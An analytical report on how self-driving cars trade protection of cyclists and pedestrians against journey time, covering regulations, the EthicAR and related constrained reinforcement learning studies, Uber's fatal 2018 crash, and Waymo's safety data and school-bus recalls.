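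A companion document covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, the system must not cause a collision and must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The first requirement works like a constraint and the second like a penalty. Sidley says the document would not change American law by itself, and thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt it.

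A careful driver is a reasonable but vague benchmark for behaviour around a cyclist. One careful driver might overtake slowly where another would wait, and both would pass a driving test. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal that manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, with no approach presumed better than another. The law would then leave much of the decision to the manufacturer.

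### Does any law set a number?

None of these texts sets a weight on harm or a price for an injury. The closest is a footnote to the 2022 EU regulation, which suggests an "indicative" limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and they define their own acceptance criteria under the regulation.

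Even a binding version of this limit would do little to determine how a car treats a cyclist. Suppose one in ten serious injuries is fatal and a car meets one cyclist an hour. Passing at once would cause one death per million hours, ten times the limit. Waiting would just meet the limit, leaving no room for any other danger. But if the car met a cyclist only once every 20 hours, passing at once would use up half of the limit, and the manufacturer could let the car do it every time. Like any limit on an average, this one allows a dangerous pass if the rest of the driving is safe enough.

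The UK government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it for now, mainly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet it. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a fleet stays below one death per 10 million hours, a company would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take about eight years to reach that total.

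The official reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show the UN taking a similar approach. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass/fail criteria. Regulators who lack the manufacturers' data may be wise not to set a number they cannot test. But a safety case can be thorough and still omit the penalty the car's software assigns to endangering someone.

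A regulator could set a minimum penalty for an injury without waiting for deaths, and check test drives against it using the break-even calculation from the previous section. Public panels could help choose the minimum. Engineers, who can see the effects of tuning, could then use any weights that met it, while the decision about acceptable risk would rest with people who have the authority to make it. The regulator would need its own estimates of harm, so that a manufacturer could not meet the minimum by underestimating the danger.

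## Does protecting other people make the car drive worse?

People would object less to a minimum penalty for injuries if it made the ride only slightly worse for passengers. In the running example, protecting the cyclist delays them by ten seconds, but that number is invented. To measure the real effect, researchers have to train the same car with and without the penalty and compare how it drives.

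### EthicAR

Dianzhao Li and Ostap Okhrin, of Dresden University of Technology, did this with a simulated car called EthicAR. Their paper first appeared as *Learning to Drive Ethically* and is now titled *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. A learned policy chooses a target speed, a sideways position and how long to take to reach them, up to two seconds. Conventional controllers then drive the car along a smooth path to that target. Li and Okhrin trained the policy on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded in American cities and tested it on 75 others.

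In "ethical" mode, each step's cost gives equal weight to three terms from the Munich planner: average risk, inequality and worst harm. In "selfish" mode, the cost counts only the car's own risk. During training, a Lagrangian multiplier enforces a limit of 0.6, 0.75 or 1.0 on the policy's expected total cost. Li and Okhrin also trained policies with the same costs as fixed penalties in the reward, and a "standard" policy with neither the limit nor the penalties. The standard policy still loses points for collisions, so it represents ordinary reinforcement learning.

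| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |
| Fixed penalty, selfish | 0.164 ± 0.112 | 0.040 ± 0.012 |
| Fixed penalty, ethical | 0.158 ± 0.135 | 0.045 ± 0.015 |
| EthicAR, selfish, limit 0.6 | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
| EthicAR, ethical, limit 0.6 | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |

The fixed penalty cut the risk to others by 60%, and ethical EthicAR cut it by 82%. With the looser limits, the risk under EthicAR rose to 0.088 and 0.099, as expected.

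When the car protected other people, the risk to its own passengers also fell, from 0.082 to 0.029. Li and Okhrin attribute this to cooperative driving, but a simpler explanation is that both risks are multiples of the same collision probability, so a manoeuvre that avoids a collision lowers both. They also say that the ethical car was safer for itself than the selfish one, but this is true at only two of the three limits. At 1.0, the selfish car's own risk was lower (0.025 against 0.031). The limit applies to a different cost in each mode, so 0.6 may be much stricter in one than in the other.

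With a fixed penalty, counting other people's risk made almost no difference (0.158 against 0.164). In the Munich planner's tests, by contrast, the ethical version did less than half as much harm to cyclists and pedestrians as the selfish one. The two results may be compatible. A selfish car still has to avoid other cars, because a collision could hurt its passengers, but hitting a cyclist would put them in little danger. Li and Okhrin do not report the risk to cyclists separately, so this difference could be missing from their total.

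Comfort hardly changed. All versions kept their accelerations below 1 m/s², the range that passengers find comfortable. Only the selfish version of EthicAR sometimes changed its acceleration abruptly enough to be mildly uncomfortable. The similarity is not very surprising, because every version used the same smooth path generator and lost points for jerky driving.

### Replaying rare dangers

Most moments in traffic carry almost no risk, so a learner that reviews its past experience at random seldom sees a dangerous one. EthicAR instead reviews the steps it predicted badly more often, a technique called prioritised experience replay. Each stored step gets a priority:

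**priority = a × error in predicted reward + (1 − a) × error in predicted harm cost**

The share a equals r/(1 + r), where r is the ratio between the two errors. The system keeps r between 0.2 and 5, so the larger error gets at most five-sixths of the weight. Suppose an ordinary step has a reward error of 0.1 and a cost error of 0.02, while a near miss has the same reward error and a cost error of 2. Their priorities are 0.087 and 1.68. If the chance of review is proportional to priority, the learner reviews the near miss about 19 times as often.

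The system also makes a smaller update each time it replays such a step, and by the end of training this correction is nearly complete. Replay therefore gives the system more chances to learn which actions lead to harm, without making harm count for more in the objective.

Li and Okhrin tested how much this mattered by removing the replay scheme. In another version, they removed the network's memory of earlier time steps. The table shows the risk to others in ethical mode.

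| Version | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EthicAR | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| Without replay scheme | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| Without memory | 0.213 | 0.145 | 0.166 |

At the strictest limit, the constrained policy without replay scored 0.165, no better than the fixed penalty's 0.158. Its risk also rose as the limit became stricter. The training curves suggest a reason. Of the three systems trained with a limit of 1.0, only the full system learned to meet it consistently.

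These results are good evidence for the method as a whole, but not for the constraint alone. To isolate the constraint's effect, the method would need to be compared with a fixed penalty combined with replay of dangerous events. The paper doesn't say whether its fixed-penalty policy used replay, and the researchers tried only one set of weights for that policy, so a heavier penalty might have done as well.

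*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) describes a similar problem in a simulated racing task. With a standard Lagrangian learner, tightening the limit widened the gap between the limit and the actual cost. If the learner doesn't respond to the limit, tightening it automatically widens the gap somewhat, and the researchers ran each setting only once. Still, a designer can't assume that a stricter limit will make a car safer.

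### What the EthicAR tests leave out

The risk scores are useful for ranking policies, but they are poor forecasts. Taken literally, a score of 0.071 means a 7% chance of serious injury. The scores are probably much too high, because the formula treats a collision as certain whenever the car's planned position coincides with the centre of another road user's predicted position. The policy was also trained to reduce the same scores used to test it, and all the tests used one simulator, MetaDrive.

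The spreads are wide, and for EthicAR's risk to others the spread is larger than the average, which suggests that many scenes had almost no risk and a few had a lot. If each average came from 75 independent scenes, the gap between 0.071 and 0.158 would be too large to attribute to chance. But the tables do not separate variation between scenes from variation between training runs, and another run of the same method might have produced different results.

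Li and Okhrin report no journey times, average speeds or completion rates for the test scenes, which is the main gap in their evidence on performance. EthicAR probably did not become much slower, because all versions earned similar rewards in training. But the reward combines speed and progress with penalties for collisions, so fewer collisions could have offset slower driving.

In one test scene, which closely resembles the running example, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-way road with dense traffic in the opposite lane. The standard car and the versions without replay or memory all tried to overtake, and the standard car left the cyclist uncomfortably little room. EthicAR stayed behind and kept the risk to others at about 0.1. Staying behind presumably took longer, but the paper doesn't report how much longer.

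In another scene, a car turned right onto the main road in front of EthicAR, which had the right of way. EthicAR moved left to give a cyclist more room and let the other car go first. The standard car and the version without replay kept their speed and hit the merging car. Being considerate was also quicker here, because a crash ends the trip.

### Speed and safety on the same scale

Li and colleagues, a different team at Tongji University in Shanghai, did measure speed. Their simulated car had to cross a junction without traffic lights. They counted a trip as frozen if the car ran out of time without making enough progress, and as a violation if the trip ended in a collision or the car broke a traffic rule.

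| Version | Average speed | Trips completed | Frozen | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 8.5 m/s | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% |
| Learned multiplier | 7.6 m/s | 74.5% | 13.1% | 12.4% |
| Layer that corrects unsafe actions | 8.7 m/s | 88.5% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Fixed safety filter | 3.8 m/s | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% |
| Adaptive safety filter | 7.3 m/s | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

The multiplier mostly replaced violations with standstills, and the car completed no more trips than before. The correcting layer almost halved violations without making the car slower. Switching from that layer to the adaptive filter reduced violations from 11.5% to 4.5% but also reduced speed by 16%.

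A large loss of performance does not necessarily make the car safer. The fixed filter left the car frozen in 86% of trips, yet its violation rate was practically the same as the adaptive filter's. The adaptive filter compares the predictions of five networks. It relaxes the safety margin when the predictions agree and tightens it when they are unusually uncertain, so the car can take a gap when uncertainty is low.

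The adaptive version takes about two seconds longer to cover 100 metres than the car without constraints, a modest delay given that it completes 17 more trips in every 100. In a harder test, a left turn through dense traffic, the gap in speed grew from 1.2 to 2.0 m/s, while violations fell from 35.3% to 7.9%. Caution therefore seems to slow the car more as traffic gets denser. However, the other road users in these tests were all vehicles, and violations don't measure injury.

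Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern on a long simulated route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway. An unconstrained learner crashed in 24% of trips. Adding a multiplier reduced this to 17%, and their full method, which also predicts how other drivers will respond, reduced it to 5%. In a left-turn test with pedestrians, the unconstrained car was the fastest but crashed much more often. The full method succeeded most often and gave the smoothest ride. Ten licensed drivers in a driving simulator drove more slowly and less smoothly than the full method. As with EthicAR, most of the improvement apparently came from giving the constrained learner better information.

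*Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) looked for trade-offs in data from real self-driving cars. The researchers scored each moment for safety, efficiency and interaction with others. A moment is Pareto-optimal if no other moment in the data is at least as good on all three scores and better on one. Only 43 moments, or 0.23%, were Pareto-optimal. They averaged 0.92 for safety and 0.94 for efficiency, compared with 0.76 and 0.80 for the rest.

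Safety and efficiency often go together in the data. This doesn't mean the cars could nearly always have been both safer and faster, because the comparison is between different moments. A car on an empty road can easily be both safe and quick, but a car stuck behind a cyclist doesn't have that option.

### Uber's one-second pause

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would keep crossing.

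The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in such cases while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

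The speeds in the NTSB report imply that the car was about 22 metres away when the pause began. Braking immediately at the software's maximum of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 28 km/h. But the software limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching that maximum took 1.4 seconds. With this limit in place, removing the pause would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. The limit on abrupt braking therefore mattered at least as much as the pause.

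Protecting others conflicts with driving smoothly, because a more sensitive car brakes more often for nothing. A penalty on expected harm would weigh the discomfort of braking against the risk. During Uber's one-second pause, the software did not make that comparison and gave the pedestrian's safety no weight. The software also would not brake hard if doing so would only soften a crash, which in effect treated an impact at 63 km/h as no worse than one at 28. Uber later changed it to brake as hard as its limits allowed in such cases.

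Streetsblog California's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites the journalist Timothy Lee, who linked the decision to passenger comfort and to Uber's goal of carrying paying passengers by the end of the year. That motive is plausible, but Uber gave investigators a different reason, which was false alarms. There were other failures besides the braking. The operator had been streaming a television show, and the NTSB criticised Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its inadequate safety culture.

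### Waymo's record

The best evidence that a car can protect other people and still provide a useful service comes from Waymo's taxis, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
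|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist injured | 86% fewer |

Waymo's cars had 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65. The taxis sometimes being empty cannot explain this difference, since cyclists are outside the car. Other researchers can check the counts because Waymo takes them from reports to the regulator and publishes the underlying data.

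A cautious car might shift danger to the drivers behind it, who may not expect it to brake. But Waymo's rear-end injury crashes were 48% less frequent than those of human drivers. They make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers, because other kinds of injury crash fell even more.

The comparison covers surface streets but not motorways, and Waymo acknowledges that no comparison with human drivers is perfect. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable result. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't prove that the cars meet the legal standard of a careful and competent driver.

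Companies do not publish the weights they give to ethical penalties, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how much of the safety improvement comes from a high penalty for harm and how much from sensors that cover every direction and aren't affected by fatigue. The safety figures also leave out journey times, so they can't show how much time passengers lose.

Waymo has reportedly made its cars drive more assertively. The published totals cannot show whether any such change affected safety, because they combine all software versions. About 100 million of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so an outsider could compare that period with earlier data. Serious injuries would still be too rare for a firm answer, since the entire record contains only about three crashes that caused them.

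### The school buses

A low average can hide dangerous behavior in particular situations. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, on 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The recall covers software released from 20 August until the 5 November release.

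In a letter quoted by GovTech, the school district in Austin, Texas, described a worse case, in which a car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were loading and unloading. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

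On 10 December 2025, Waymo notified the regulator of the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB is also investigating the Austin cases, including one on 12 January, a month after the recall. The software update may therefore not have fixed the problem completely.

The evidence doesn't show that Waymo set the weight on delay too high. A car that slows down and then passes a bus may do so because the penalty for delay outweighs the penalty for risking harm to a child, or because its software is wrong about when the legal duty to stop ends. Both faults look the same to an observer, but a high enough penalty for harm would correct only the first. Tesla's rolling stop was different because the company had deliberately programmed it.

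Two later recalls also involve cars that kept driving when they should have stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says Waymo's cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers up to 3,871 vehicles. These cases do not prove that the software favours progress over safety, because a car that waits too long is less likely to trigger a recall.

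### When safety costs time

Protecting other people makes the car drive little or no worse while it still has mistakes to correct. Better predictions, more practice with rare dangers and constant attention can make it safer without making it slower. Avoiding a crash also usually benefits both the passengers and the people outside the car, and it lets the trip continue.

Protecting other people conflicts with saving time when the only faster options left put someone else at risk, as in the running example. Uncertainty makes this conflict worse, because the car will then brake either too often or too late.

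Better driving can still shorten the delay. Suppose the car predicts a gap in the oncoming traffic, waits 4 seconds and then passes with plenty of room, causing 1 unit of expected harm. This is 6 seconds quicker than waiting until the road widens, and just as safe. It is also quicker and safer than passing slowly. Only passing at once is faster, and the car now rejects that option at any weight above 4/9 (about 0.44), down from 10/9. A more capable car can protect the cyclist at a lower weight, but the passenger still arrives 4 seconds later than if the car had passed at once.
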